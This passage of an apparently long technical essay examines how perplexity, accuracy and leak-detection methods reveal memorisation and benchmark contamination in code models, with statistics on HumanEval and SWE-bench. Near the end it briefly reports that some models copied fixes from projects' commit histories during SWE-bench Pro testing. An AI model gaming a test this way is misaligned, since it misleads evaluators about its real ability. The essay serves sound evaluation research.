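The researchers finetuned models at different learning rates and tracked each training problem over six epochs. Some models ended with nearly perfect accuracy on the training problems but differed greatly from each other in accuracy on new ones. The models that did better on new problems had more often solved a training problem with their own reasoning before they copied the official solution.

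In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The training solution works out the May figure in one sentence and the total in another. A model that combines both steps in a single sentence and gets 72 has solved the problem without copying that solution.

For models finetuned on GSM8K, the researchers used the measure to predict the gap between training and test accuracy, and the predicted and actual gaps had a correlation of 0.98. The three other methods they tried, including one based on how far the weights had moved from their starting values, had correlations between −0.72 and 0.59. The comparison favours the new measure somewhat, since the researchers chose its perplexity threshold to give the best prediction of test accuracy. But a threshold chosen using one to three training runs also worked well on other runs.

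They also used pre-memorisation accuracy to decide what data to add. When they generated more examples like the problems where it was low, the model needed about half as much new data to reach a given GSM8K accuracy as it did with randomly chosen examples. This suggests that low pre-memorisation accuracy identifies problems the model has not really learned to solve.

Applying the measure to Ruan and colleagues' code experiment would require unit tests for the CodeFeedback problems, to check the model's answers during training. The threshold would also be harder to set. Short pieces of code can be so predictable that their perplexity is low before any finetuning, and the measure would then treat them as memorised from the start. This could be avoided by counting a solution as memorised only after its perplexity had fallen well below its initial value.

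Even then, the measure would predict results only on new problems that resemble the training problems. The GSM8K and MATH test problems came from the same sources as the training problems, but HumanEval differs from CodeFeedback. A high value would show that the model had learned to solve CodeFeedback problems before copying their answers, which is only part of what a HumanEval score is meant to measure.

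### The missing experiment

None of these studies tracked all three of HumanEval perplexity, HumanEval accuracy and accuracy on rewritten HumanEval problems during the same finetuning run. Ruan and colleagues measured the first two. The MBPP+ experiment compared original and rewritten problems, but the model had trained on the originals.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to answering this question with BigCodeBench. They compared three checkpoints from each of two supervised finetuning runs: an early one, the one with the lowest validation loss, and a late one. The perplexities below are calculated from the published losses.

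| Model | Checkpoint | Validation perplexity | Accuracy | HMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Early | 1.38 | 35.96% | 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lowest loss | 1.35 | 37.72% | 0.173 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Late | 1.39 | 39.47% | 0.180 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Early | 1.38 | 35.96% | 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Lowest loss | 1.34 | 40.79% | 0.186 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Late | 1.37 | 42.54% | 0.222 |

Perplexity, accuracy and HMI all rose between the lowest-loss and late checkpoints, which gives some support to the view that rising perplexity is a warning. But HMI also rose earlier, while perplexity was falling, and it differed between the early and late checkpoints even though their perplexity was almost the same. In these runs, HMI followed the length of training more closely than it followed perplexity. The rise in perplexity was also tiny compared with the one on HumanEval. HMI alone doesn't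 show whether the models solved fewer rewritten problems or only wrote programs closer to the reference solutions.

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) tested seven models on fixing more than 1,000 bugs, before and after changing the surrounding code without changing what it did. It then examined whether any drop in success was related to the model's loss on the original code, used as a measure of familiarity. The same approach on HumanEval could show whether the problems with the largest rise in perplexity are also the ones whose rewritten versions the model fails.

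The missing experiment would repeat Ruan and colleagues' CodeFeedback run, saving a checkpoint before training and at least once per epoch. At each checkpoint, the researchers would measure perplexity on corrected reference solutions and accuracy on both HumanEval+ and versions of its problems with one piece of logic changed. The three views imply different results for accuracy on the changed problems.

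| View | Rewritten problems up to epoch 2 | Rewritten problems from epoch 2 to epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising perplexity warns of harmful memorisation | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls as perplexity climbs |
| Rising perplexity is harmless | Accuracy rises | Accuracy holds steady or improves |
| The gain comes from leaked problems | Accuracy rises much less than on the originals | Little further change |

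The last prediction is the least certain, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded problems can improve results on other problems too. The researchers would therefore repeat the run without the CodeFeedback examples that resemble HumanEval. If the gap between original and rewritten problems shrank, the removed examples had probably caused part of it. A further run on HumanEval itself would provide a comparison, since it should lower perplexity on the reference solutions and widen the gap.

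Researchers should also measure perplexity on the rewritten solutions, to check whether finetuning made the model forget official solutions it had seen in pretraining. If it did, perplexity should start higher and rise less on the rewritten solutions, which would be new to the model, than on the official ones. If perplexity started at about the same level and rose equally on both, forgetting would be unlikely to explain the rise.

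Each problem would need several rewritten versions, because a score on 164 problems has a standard error of about 3.9 points. With three versions of each, the standard error would be between 2.3 points, if the model's results on the versions were independent, and 3.9, if it always passed or failed all three together. Repeating the training several times with different random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs. The original training run was short, so writing and checking the new problems would be most of the work.

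## Can perplexity reveal that a benchmark was leaked?

Training on HumanEval's reference solutions should lower perplexity on them, whereas it rose from 1.66 to 4.08 in Ruan and colleagues' experiment. Unusually low perplexity is therefore a possible sign of a leak. This sign is most useful when a model's developers keep its training data secret, because outsiders can't search that data for benchmark problems.

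Low perplexity on a benchmark is weak evidence of a leak by itself. The model's starting perplexity of 1.66 on HumanEval is far below the 13.1 it had on ordinary text before hyperfitting. Leaked solutions could explain the gap, but code is also more regular than prose, and a HumanEval prompt describes what the function should do. To interpret the 1.66, an evaluator would need to know the model's perplexity on similar code that was not in its training data.

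### Comparing the benchmark with other text

Li (2023), in *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, considered a benchmark's perplexity uninformative on its own and proposed comparing it with that of two other sets of text. The memorised baseline is text that was probably in the model's training data, and the clean baseline is text written after the model's release. Both should match the benchmark in source, format and length. For each text, the evaluator calculates the base-2 logarithm of its perplexity, so 1.66 becomes 0.73 and 4.08 becomes 2.03. If a model averaged 0.6 on the memorised baseline, 1.1 on the clean baseline and 0.7 on the benchmark, the benchmark's closeness to the memorised baseline would suggest a leak. The method requires token probabilities and a good guess about what the model trained on.

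Li tested GPT-3 and three LLaMA models on text benchmarks, but not on HumanEval. Three reading benchmarks with passages from Wikipedia looked largely memorised, and a set of multiple-choice quizzes did not. But Li scored only the passages of the reading benchmarks, because no fresh questions and answers were available for comparison. The models had trained on Wikipedia, so the passages would have looked memorised even if the benchmarks had never leaked.

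A clean baseline for HumanEval would need new functions for equally common tasks, and programmers have already written most simple functions many times.

In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT reword the benchmark three times to produce comparison text. They measured perplexity on the answers and n-gram accuracy, which tests whether a model can continue a benchmark text exactly. For 5-gram accuracy, they cut each example at five random points and checked whether the model's next five tokens under greedy decoding matched the original. N-gram accuracy can be computed from generated text alone, without the token probabilities that perplexity requires.

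They then calculated how much worse the model did on the reworded text:

$$\delta = \frac{M_{\text{orig}} - M_{\text{ref}}}{M_{\text{orig}}} \times 100\%$$

M is the model's n-gram accuracy on the original or the reworded benchmark. For perplexity, the subtraction is reversed because lower is better. In the paper's example, a model with 38.47% accuracy on the original and 21.52% on the reworded versions has a δ of about 44%.

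Part of that drop may come from ChatGPT's style of writing. To cancel this out, Xu and colleagues calculated δ separately for a benchmark's training and test sets and subtracted one from the other. A large positive difference suggests that the model trained on the training set. A difference near zero is ambiguous, because the model may have seen both sets or neither. HumanEval has only a test set, so an evaluator could calculate δ but could not make this correction.

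Xu and colleagues applied the method to 31 open models on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and found signs that about half had trained on the benchmarks' training sets, which is often legitimate. The clearest evidence of test leakage was that Qwen-1.8B correctly completed every tested 5-gram in 25 problems from the MATH test set. The researchers could not set a general threshold for average scores, because the expected difference depends on the model's size and training.

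### Scoring the least likely tokens

An average over a whole text can hide the tokens that matter most. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it, so a leak should show mainly in the difficult ones. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore proposed Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens:

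$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in \text{Min-K\%}} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

E is the number of tokens in that group. With their K of 20, the score for a 50-token solution depends on its ten least likely tokens. A high score means even those tokens were fairly predictable, which suggests the model has seen the text. The method needs token probabilities but no training data. Wang, Chen and colleagues used much the same calculation to estimate how well base models already knew their finetuning data.

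Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on 394 old and 394 new Wikipedia pages about events. They measured AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random training text as more familiar than a random unseen one, where guessing would score 0.5. Min-K% averaged 0.72, a modest improvement over 0.67 for perplexity. Both methods would often be wrong about a single text.

They also deliberately leaked four text benchmarks into LLaMA-7B. Detection was harder when the model had seen an example fewer times or had trained at a lower learning rate. The Wikipedia tests showed that detection was also harder for short texts, which is a problem for HumanEval because its solutions can be as short as `return len(string)`. The least likely 20% of those four tokens is less than one token, so the score would depend on one token at most.

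*Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) notes that methods of this kind were designed mainly for natural language. Researchers still use them on code. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026), for example, uses Min-K% to check whether its test solutions might have been in the models' training data.

### Measuring how alike a model's programs are

Perplexity is calculated from token probabilities, which commercial services often don't reveal. *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called CDD that needs only the programs a model writes. It assumes that a model that has memorised a solution will keep writing it, even when tokens are sampled at random.

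For each benchmark prompt, the evaluator generates one program with greedy decoding and 50 more at a temperature of 0.8. The evaluator then counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn each sampled program into the greedy one. The share of samples that are close to the greedy program is the peakedness:

$$\text{Peak} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{ED}(s_i, s_0) \le \alpha\, l\bigr]$$

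s₀ is the greedy program, the other s terms are the n samples, ED is the number of edits, and l is the length of the longest program, capped at 100 tokens. Dong and colleagues set α to 0.05, which allows five edits in a 100-token program. They counted a problem as leaked if its peakedness was above 0.01. With 50 samples, one close match is enough, because it gives a peakedness of 0.02.

CDD was tested on code using CodeLlama-7B and CodeGen-6.7B, finetuned on HumanEval in many different ways. It separated leaked cases from unleaked ones with an AUC of 0.761, compared with 0.565 for Min-K%. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

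*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) found nearly the reverse. Sela finetuned small Pythia models for three epochs on 100 HumanEval problems, plus one, five or ten copies of another 32, then tested how well each method distinguished those 32 from 32 problems the model had not seen. The table shows the share of problems each method classified correctly for the largest model, which has 410 million parameters.

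| Finetuning method | Copies | Perplexity | Min-K% | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10 | 67% | 70% | 50% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 59% | 64% | 50% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5 | 97% | 100% | 53% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Full finetuning | 1 | 64% | 73% | 52% |
| Full finetuning | 5 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Full finetuning | 10 | 100% | 100% | 72% |

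Perplexity fell on leaked problems well before the model began to write the same program every time. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar delay on MATH, where it took far fewer copies of the problems to lower loss than to raise accuracy.

For a single copy, scores of 53% or 59% are hard to distinguish from guessing. With 64 problems, the standard error at chance level is about six percentage points, and Sela chose each threshold to give the best result on the same problems. The 73% for Min-K% is more convincing, although the model had seen each leaked problem three times by then, once per epoch.

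The two studies tested perplexity under different conditions. Dong and colleagues leaked some problems in reworded form with a different correct solution, and training on these need not make the official solution more probable. They also combined results from two models and many training settings, so a perplexity that was low for one model could be normal for another. One of their learning rates was 0.00000004, which may have been too small to change the model much. Sela, by contrast, leaked exact copies, tested one model at a time, and measured perplexity on the prompts.

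CDD may also work better on larger models. Sela points out that LoRA at rank 8 trains about 4 million weights in a 7-billion-parameter model but fewer than 1 million in the largest Pythia model, which may be too few to memorise solutions. Overall, perplexity can reveal repeated exact copies when there is a fair comparison, and CDD can find some reworded leaks that perplexity misses.

Dong and colleagues also ran CDD on two versions of ChatGPT from 2023, with stricter settings that counted a problem as leaked only if more than 20% of the samples exactly matched the greedy program. CDD flagged 24% of HumanEval problems for the June version and 41% for the November version. It flagged none of 90 new, easy problems from the contest site Codeforces.

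These figures are suggestive, but the two benchmarks differ in solution length and difficulty as well as age. Suppose a model gives each token of a program a probability of 0.95. It will reproduce the program exactly in about 0.6% of samples if the program has 100 tokens, but in about 60% if it has ten. Under the stricter settings, CDD would then flag any program shorter than about 32 tokens, whether or not it was leaked. Many HumanEval solutions are that short, while contest programs are usually longer. ChatGPT also solved fewer than 8% of the Codeforces problems, and a model that can't solve a problem is likely to write something different each time.

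A version of HumanEval with new function signatures, and with the descriptions translated into German, French and Chinese, gives a better comparison. On it, the share of flagged problems fell to about 10% for both versions of ChatGPT. The solutions should have been about as long as before, so length probably doesn't explain the drop. But the less familiar prompts may have made the models less certain even if they had not memorised anything.

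CDD could also mistake ordinary finetuning for a leak. In Ruan and colleagues' mathematics run, ten epochs of training made the model more certain and its answers more alike, even though it had not trained on the test problems. If the same happened in their code run, CDD would flag more HumanEval problems at epoch 10 than at the start, while the rise in perplexity would be evidence against a recent leak.

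### When perplexity is misleading

Short, conventional programs can have low perplexity without a leak. If a model gives each of the four tokens in `return len(string)` a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is 1.05, so a leak could hardly lower it further.

Low perplexity on a reference solution is stronger evidence of a leak when the solution is long and contains arbitrary choices, and stronger still when it contains a mistake. For example, HumanEval's date-checking solution is missing a pair of brackets. A competent model would be unlikely to predict that error without having seen the solution, so high probability on it would be much stronger evidence of a leak than high probability on a correct one-line function. An evaluator could therefore examine perplexity on HumanEval's defective reference solutions separately.

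Perplexity and n-gram accuracy can also give conflicting results. *CodeReviewQA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured both on two collections of code reviews, in which a model has to revise code in response to a reviewer's comment.

| Collection | Llama-3.1-70B perplexity | Llama-3.1-70B 5-gram accuracy | Qwen2.5-72B perplexity | Qwen2.5-72B 5-gram accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer (older) | 4.1 | 28.1% | 3.6 | 30.7% |
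| CodeReview-New | 4.4 | 40.3% | 3.9 | 42.6% |

Both models have lower perplexity on the older collection, which suggests it is more familiar to them, but higher 5-gram accuracy on the newer one, which suggests the opposite. Lin and colleagues suggest that the older reviews shaped the models' general predictions early in training, while the models reproduce the exact wording of the newer reviews better because those appeared later.

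The same disagreement could arise without a leak. Suppose a model ranks 80% of the tokens in one text first, giving each a probability of 0.9, and gives each of the others a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is 1.72, and if hits and misses are independent, the chance of getting five tokens in a row right is 33%. In another text, the model ranks 90% of the tokens first with the same probability but gives each of the others only 0.001. Perplexity and the chance of getting five in a row right are both higher, at 2.19 and 59%. A few very surprising tokens raise perplexity a lot but spoil only a few 5-grams. Revised code also repeats much of the original code, which the model can copy from the prompt, so differences in the amount of repetition could matter.

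Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) observed a similar split between memorisation and perplexity during training in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They took a partly trained model, trained it once on a batch of Wikipedia text held out from the training data, then resumed ordinary training. They counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it first. On the held-out batch, the share of memorised tokens dropped quickly and then levelled off, while perplexity kept rising. The share levelled off at a higher value in larger models.

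Perplexity alone would have suggested that the model was still forgetting the batch. The plateau reflects more than memory, because a good language model ranks many tokens first even in text it has never seen. Repeating the batch several times before resuming training raised the plateau only slightly. The experiment shows that rising perplexity is weak evidence of how much a model can still reproduce, but not how much of the plateau came from a single exposure to the batch.

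Later training can weaken the signs of an earlier leak, so normal perplexity doesn't prove that a benchmark never leaked. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the perplexity of 1.66 before finetuning is therefore better evidence of what was in Meta's pretraining data than the 4.08 afterwards.

### Methods that look past the wording

A model can learn what a program does and later write it in a different way. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for this by running the code. They gave a model the first line of a function from its training data, together with some of the preceding code but without the function's description. An AI coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs and compared the results:

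$$\text{Sim}_{\text{func}}(x, x^\star) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{Exec}(x, I_k) = \text{Exec}(x^\star, I_k)\bigr]$$

Here x is the original function, x* is the model's version, and each I is one of the N inputs. Exec covers everything the program does, including errors and changes to files.

A match could also occur because the function has an obvious completion, so Meeus and colleagues ran the same test on a reference model that had not trained on that code. They counted a function as functionally memorised if the target model's completion matched its behaviour on at least 80% of inputs without closely matching its text, and the reference model's completion matched its behaviour on fewer than 80%.

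For Olmo-3-32B, the reference was an earlier checkpoint of the same model, saved before the training stage that included the code. Between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions met the definition, depending on the dataset and programming language. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model reproduced these values in completely restructured code and matched 80% of the outputs, while the reference model matched none.

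Comparing text would have missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. About two-thirds of the functions flagged for similar text did not behave like the originals, often because they shared only routine code with them.

The reference model is the weak point of this comparison. The later checkpoint had trained on much more than the functions in the test, so some of the apparent memorisation may instead be improved programming ability. To limit this problem, the researchers chose functions with specific logic that would be hard to guess. The reference model had also already trained on some of the code.

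The method would need changes to work on HumanEval, because any program that solves a problem should behave like the reference solution, so matching behaviour only measures accuracy. An evaluator could instead remove the problem descriptions and check whether the model still writes the right function. This test would work best when the function's name reveals little about what it does, and it would still require a comparable model that was not trained on the benchmark.

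Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, compare the tasks themselves, so they need access to the training data but not to the model. A language model rewrites each benchmark and training task in a standard format. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that reflect its meaning, then scores how similar each pair is. Pairs that score below 0.6 count as unrelated and those above 0.9 as identical. For the rest, a language model chooses one of four labels:

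- *Functionally identical* tasks have interchangeable solutions.
- *Nearly identical* tasks differ in a small requirement, such as returning a maximum or returning it with its position.
- *Shared logic* means that the goals differ but the main method is the same.
- *Unrelated* tasks have no meaningful overlap.

Finally, TRACER discards pairs that involve only trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, because these appear in many tutorials. This filter removed about 19% of the pairs it would otherwise have reported.

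Di and colleagues tested TRACER on 540 hand-labelled pairs. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases found. With GPT-5 as the language model, TRACER scored 0.91 overall. For HumanEval, it scored 0.99 with the CodeAlpaca training set, 0.93 with Magicoder's and 0.90 with Evol-CodeAlpaca, though each of these three scores comes from only 60 pairs.

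They also merged the three kinds of overlap into one category to compare TRACER with older methods. TRACER's F1 was 0.92, compared with 0.65 for Riddell and colleagues' program matching and 0.29 for the detector by Yang, Chiang and colleagues. That detector produced no false positives but found only 17% of the overlaps. The comparison favours TRACER somewhat, because its own categories define what counts as a leak, and they include pairs of tasks that share only a method, which many people would not call a leak.

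CodeFeedback is public, so researchers could run TRACER on it. This would be a better test for leaked problems in Ruan and colleagues' finetuning data than any perplexity figure. It would not show whether the model had learned anything from the overlapping tasks, and the filter for trivial tasks could exclude a good part of HumanEval. Outsiders also can't use TRACER to check Meta's pretraining data, because they can't search it.

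### What the four combinations can mean

Perplexity and accuracy together rule out some explanations for a change during finetuning, but they always leave more than one. Ruan and colleagues' HumanEval run fits the third row of the table up to epoch 2 and the fourth row after that.

| Perplexity on reference solutions | Accuracy | Explanations that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The official solutions leaked into the finetuning data. The model learned HumanEval's style from similar exercises. It became better at Python in general. |
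| Falls | Stays flat | The official solutions leaked, but in too few copies to change the score. The model learned the style of the solutions without learning to solve more problems. It could already solve nearly all of them. |
| Rises | Rises | The model learned to solve more problems, often with programs unlike the official ones. It became more certain of choices that were mostly right. Reworded problems leaked with different solutions. It forgot official solutions from pretraining while improving in other ways. |
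| Rises | Stays flat | The model became more certain without solving more problems. It replaced one correct way of writing a function with another. It memorised its training data in a way that does harm only on less familiar problems. It forgot the wording of leaked solutions but can still solve the problems. |

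## What a reported HumanEval score supports today

Model release notes and papers on new training methods usually report one HumanEval percentage per model. The percentage doesn't show how the evaluators ran the test, how they chose the checkpoint or which problems the model solved. Any of these can matter more than the few points that often separate models.

### Who still uses HumanEval

HumanEval can no longer separate the strongest models. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which could recite nearly the whole benchmark, solved all 164 problems. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several developers of leading models now omit scores on older tests such as MMLU, where some models score above 90%. It adds that a developer may omit a result because of cost or marketing, so a missing score doesn't prove that a test has become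 too easy.

HumanEval is still useful for weaker models. *IronLLM* (2026) includes it in tests of models with up to about a billion parameters, and says most benchmarks are too hard for models this small. Developers also run it on much larger base models.

| Base model | Parameters | HumanEval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2 billion | 37.20% | *dQwen3.5* (2026) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 68.90% | *dQwen3.5* |
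| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 69.5% | *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 76.8% | *DeepSeek-V4* |

Two different teams ran the tests, so these figures don't show that Qwen3.5-9B is nearly as good at Python as a model about 30 times its size.

HumanEval also appears in many papers on diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a blank text over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, uses it to compare such models with each other and with Qwen2.5 7B, a conventional language model. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses HumanEval+, the version with more tests, to study how instructions about format, persona and urgency affect a model's code.

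Besides the 18 defective reference solutions that the EvalPlus team found, HumanEval has tests that miss some wrong programs. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports a manual check of programs from six models, which found 19 wrong ones that had passed every test. One, from GPT-3.5, failed when the input x was 0, a case the tests didn't cover. If each model wrote one program per problem, the 19 were about 4% of the passing programs. The true share of wrong programs is probably higher, since EvalPlus's extra tests rejected about one in seven of GPT-4's passing programs.

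Many of the problems are also very easy. *MHPP* (2024) classes 29 of the 164 problems (17.7%) as basic exercises in skills such as arithmetic and string handling. Two capable models will usually both solve these, so fewer than 164 problems help distinguish them.

### Different scores for the same model

On HumanEval+, Qwen3.5-9B solved 103 problems (62.80%) in *dQwen3.5* and 70 (42.68%) in *Think Twice* (2026), a report on another family of small models. The gap of 33 problems is larger than the 21 that Ruan and colleagues' model gained from finetuning, and it apparently comes only from how the two teams ran the test. *Think Twice* used the same prompts and scoring for every model, which makes its comparisons more consistent, but those prompts may suit some models better than others.

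Sampling settings can matter as much. *Test-Time Scaling for Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Aware Remasking* (2026) reports that raising one decoding threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 could increase the single-attempt score of Dream, a diffusion model, from about 20% to about 30%. On HumanEval, Dream wrote normal programs at a temperature of 0 but often produced nothing usable at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.3.

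A HumanEval score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* reports a pass@1 of 45.2% and a pass@8 of 92.0% for EngGPT2. A headline could correctly give either figure as the model's HumanEval score.

The best comparison for a finetuned model's HumanEval score is its base model's score, measured by the same team with the same settings. Even then, some of the gain may come from the model learning to answer in the format the scoring software requires.

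### Comparing two models on 164 problems

Suppose model A solves 83 problems and model B solves 77, the totals at epochs 10 and 2 of Ruan and colleagues' run. If the models had been tested on separate sets of problems, the 3.7-point difference would have a standard error of about 5.5 points. But both were tested on the same problems, so the difference depends only on the problems that one model solved and the other failed.

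If A and B are equally good, each problem that only one of them solves is as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. Let D be the number of such problems and a the number that only A solves. When A is ahead, the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=a}^{D}\binom{D}{i}\frac{1}{2^{D}}$$

Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test, and by convention they treat a p below 5% as evidence of a real difference.

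| Problems only one model solves | Only A | Only B | p | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3.1% | 1.5 points |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 7.0% | 1.7 points |
| 30 | 18 | 12 | 36% | 3.3 points |

Model A solves 83 problems and model B solves 77 in every row. If the models differ on only six problems, all solved by A, there is fair evidence that A is better. If they differ on 30, a lead of this size would be common between equally good models. A six-problem lead is significant at the 5% level only if A solves every problem that B solves, because even one problem that only B solves raises the p-value above 5%.

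A lead of five problems or fewer can't give a p-value below 5%. In *dQwen3.5*, the 9-billion-parameter diffusion model scores 64.02% after training on 50 billion tokens and 62.20% after 100 billion. The difference is three problems, so p is at least 25%, and the scores aren't good evidence that the extra training did harm.

DeepSeek treats scores within 0.3 points of each other as equal, but one HumanEval problem is worth 0.61 points, so a single problem counts as a difference under this rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 12 problems. This lead passes the 5% test if no more than 30 problems were solved by only one of the two models, which means a split of at least 21 to 9 in Pro's favour.

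Evaluators can run this test only if they know which problems each model solved, and few reports include this. The test also treats the two sets of programs as fixed, but if the models sample programs at random, another run would change some of the results. It is therefore better to generate several programs per problem and compare the average success rates. A small p-value shows only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and leaked problems can produce one as easily as better programming can.

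### Reporting the best checkpoint

Reporting the best of ten checkpoints inflates a HumanEval score even if all ten are equally good. How much it inflates the score depends on how often the checkpoints' results differ on the same problem.

Suppose every checkpoint has the same chance p_i of solving problem i, and the results are otherwise independent. The number of problems solved then has a variance of Σp_i(1 − p_i). Two checkpoints disagree on an average of D = 2Σp_i(1 − p_i) problems, so the standard deviation of each total is the square root of D/2. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

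$$\text{expected bias} \approx 1.54\sqrt{D/2}\ \text{problems}$$

| Problems on which two checkpoints disagree | Expected bias, problems | Expected bias, points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 82 (every problem is a coin toss) | 9.9 | 6.0 |

With 30 disagreements, picking the best of ten checkpoints produces an average lead of six problems over an equally good model with only one checkpoint. A's lead over B is also six problems. Checkpoints from neighbouring epochs are often more alike than this calculation assumes, which makes the bias smaller. Some checkpoints are also truly better than others, so part of the gain from choosing is real.

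Ruan and colleagues published HumanEval scores for five checkpoints after the start of training, so readers can see how much the choice of checkpoint affects the reported score. The best score is 50.61% and the average is 48.9%. The last checkpoint ties for the best, so a developer who had decided in advance to use the final model would also have reported 50.61%.

The same bias arises when researchers use the test problems to choose sampling settings. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) reports the best result from a search over inference settings. *ELF-REG* (2026) tuned one setting on separate validation data for mathematics, but on MBPP and HumanEval for code. It then averaged results over 16 random seeds for generation. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in sampling, but the chosen setting may still happen to suit these particular problems.

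A developer can avoid selection bias in a HumanEval score by using other problems, such as coding exercises left out of the finetuning data, to choose the checkpoint and settings, and then running HumanEval once at the end.

### The same trouble in newer benchmarks

Newer coding benchmarks have had similar problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each, a model must fix a reported bug in a large codebase and pass tests it can't see. OpenAI helped create the benchmark but stopped publishing scores on it, and explains why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

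OpenAI's engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details, such as a particular function name, that the task never mentioned. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, the other 362 probably have fewer faults of this kind. But if those 82 tasks are impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can't score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

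OpenAI found that some models had such knowledge by having GPT-5 question three other models, over up to 15 turns, about what they had memorised of each task. GPT-5.2 produced the official fix from a short piece of a task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the official change word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI published selected examples without a leakage rate for the whole benchmark, so the examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks but don't show how many points this added to their scores.

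Memorisation can help more here than on HumanEval, because a test may pass only if the code uses a function name that the task doesn't mention. A model that has memorised the official solution is more likely to use that name. In such a case, memorisation could explain both the low perplexity on the official solution and the pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these tasks were broken too. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI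 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

### Which safeguards work against which leaks

Copying from a commit history happens during the test, so being careful with training data would not prevent it. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by which safeguards fail to stop them.

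| Type | What reaches the model | What can prevent or expose it | What doesn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test problem, exact or reworded | Keeping the problems private, or removing them from training data | – |
| Derivative | The material from which someone wrote the problem | Tracking the problem's sources | Keeping the problems private |
| Temporal | An outcome that became known before training ended | Asking about outcomes still unknown at that time | Tracking the problem's sources |
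| Distributional | Many problems with the same pattern | Altering problems without changing the skill they test | Writing new problems after training ends |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolating the test and reviewing its logs | Any control on training data |

HumanEval is most exposed to direct and distributional leaks. A company could replace it with 164 private problems of the same kind, which would stop direct leaks. But a model finetuned on hundreds of thousands of short Python exercises, as phi-1 was, would still have an advantage on those problems. Acquired leaks are not a concern when a model writes a function without tools or internet access.

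Angulo and colleagues separate direct leaks from derivative ones by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. By this test, the CodeAlpaca exercise on adding the numbers from 1 to n is a direct leak only if it came from HumanEval.

### Correcting a leaked score

Some researchers try to keep using a leaked benchmark by correcting the score. They change how the model selects tokens so that it can't easily reproduce a memorised answer, and treat the remaining accuracy as the model's real ability.

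Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods on GSM8K in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*. They finetuned Llama-2-7B to make a clean model, then made a leaked model by training the clean one further on data that included 660 of the 1,319 test questions. A perfect correction would give the leaked model the same chance of success on each question as the clean model.

Earlier studies compared only the two models' average accuracy. Let Δ(q) be the corrected model's chance of solving question q minus the clean model's chance. The error in the average and the average error per question are

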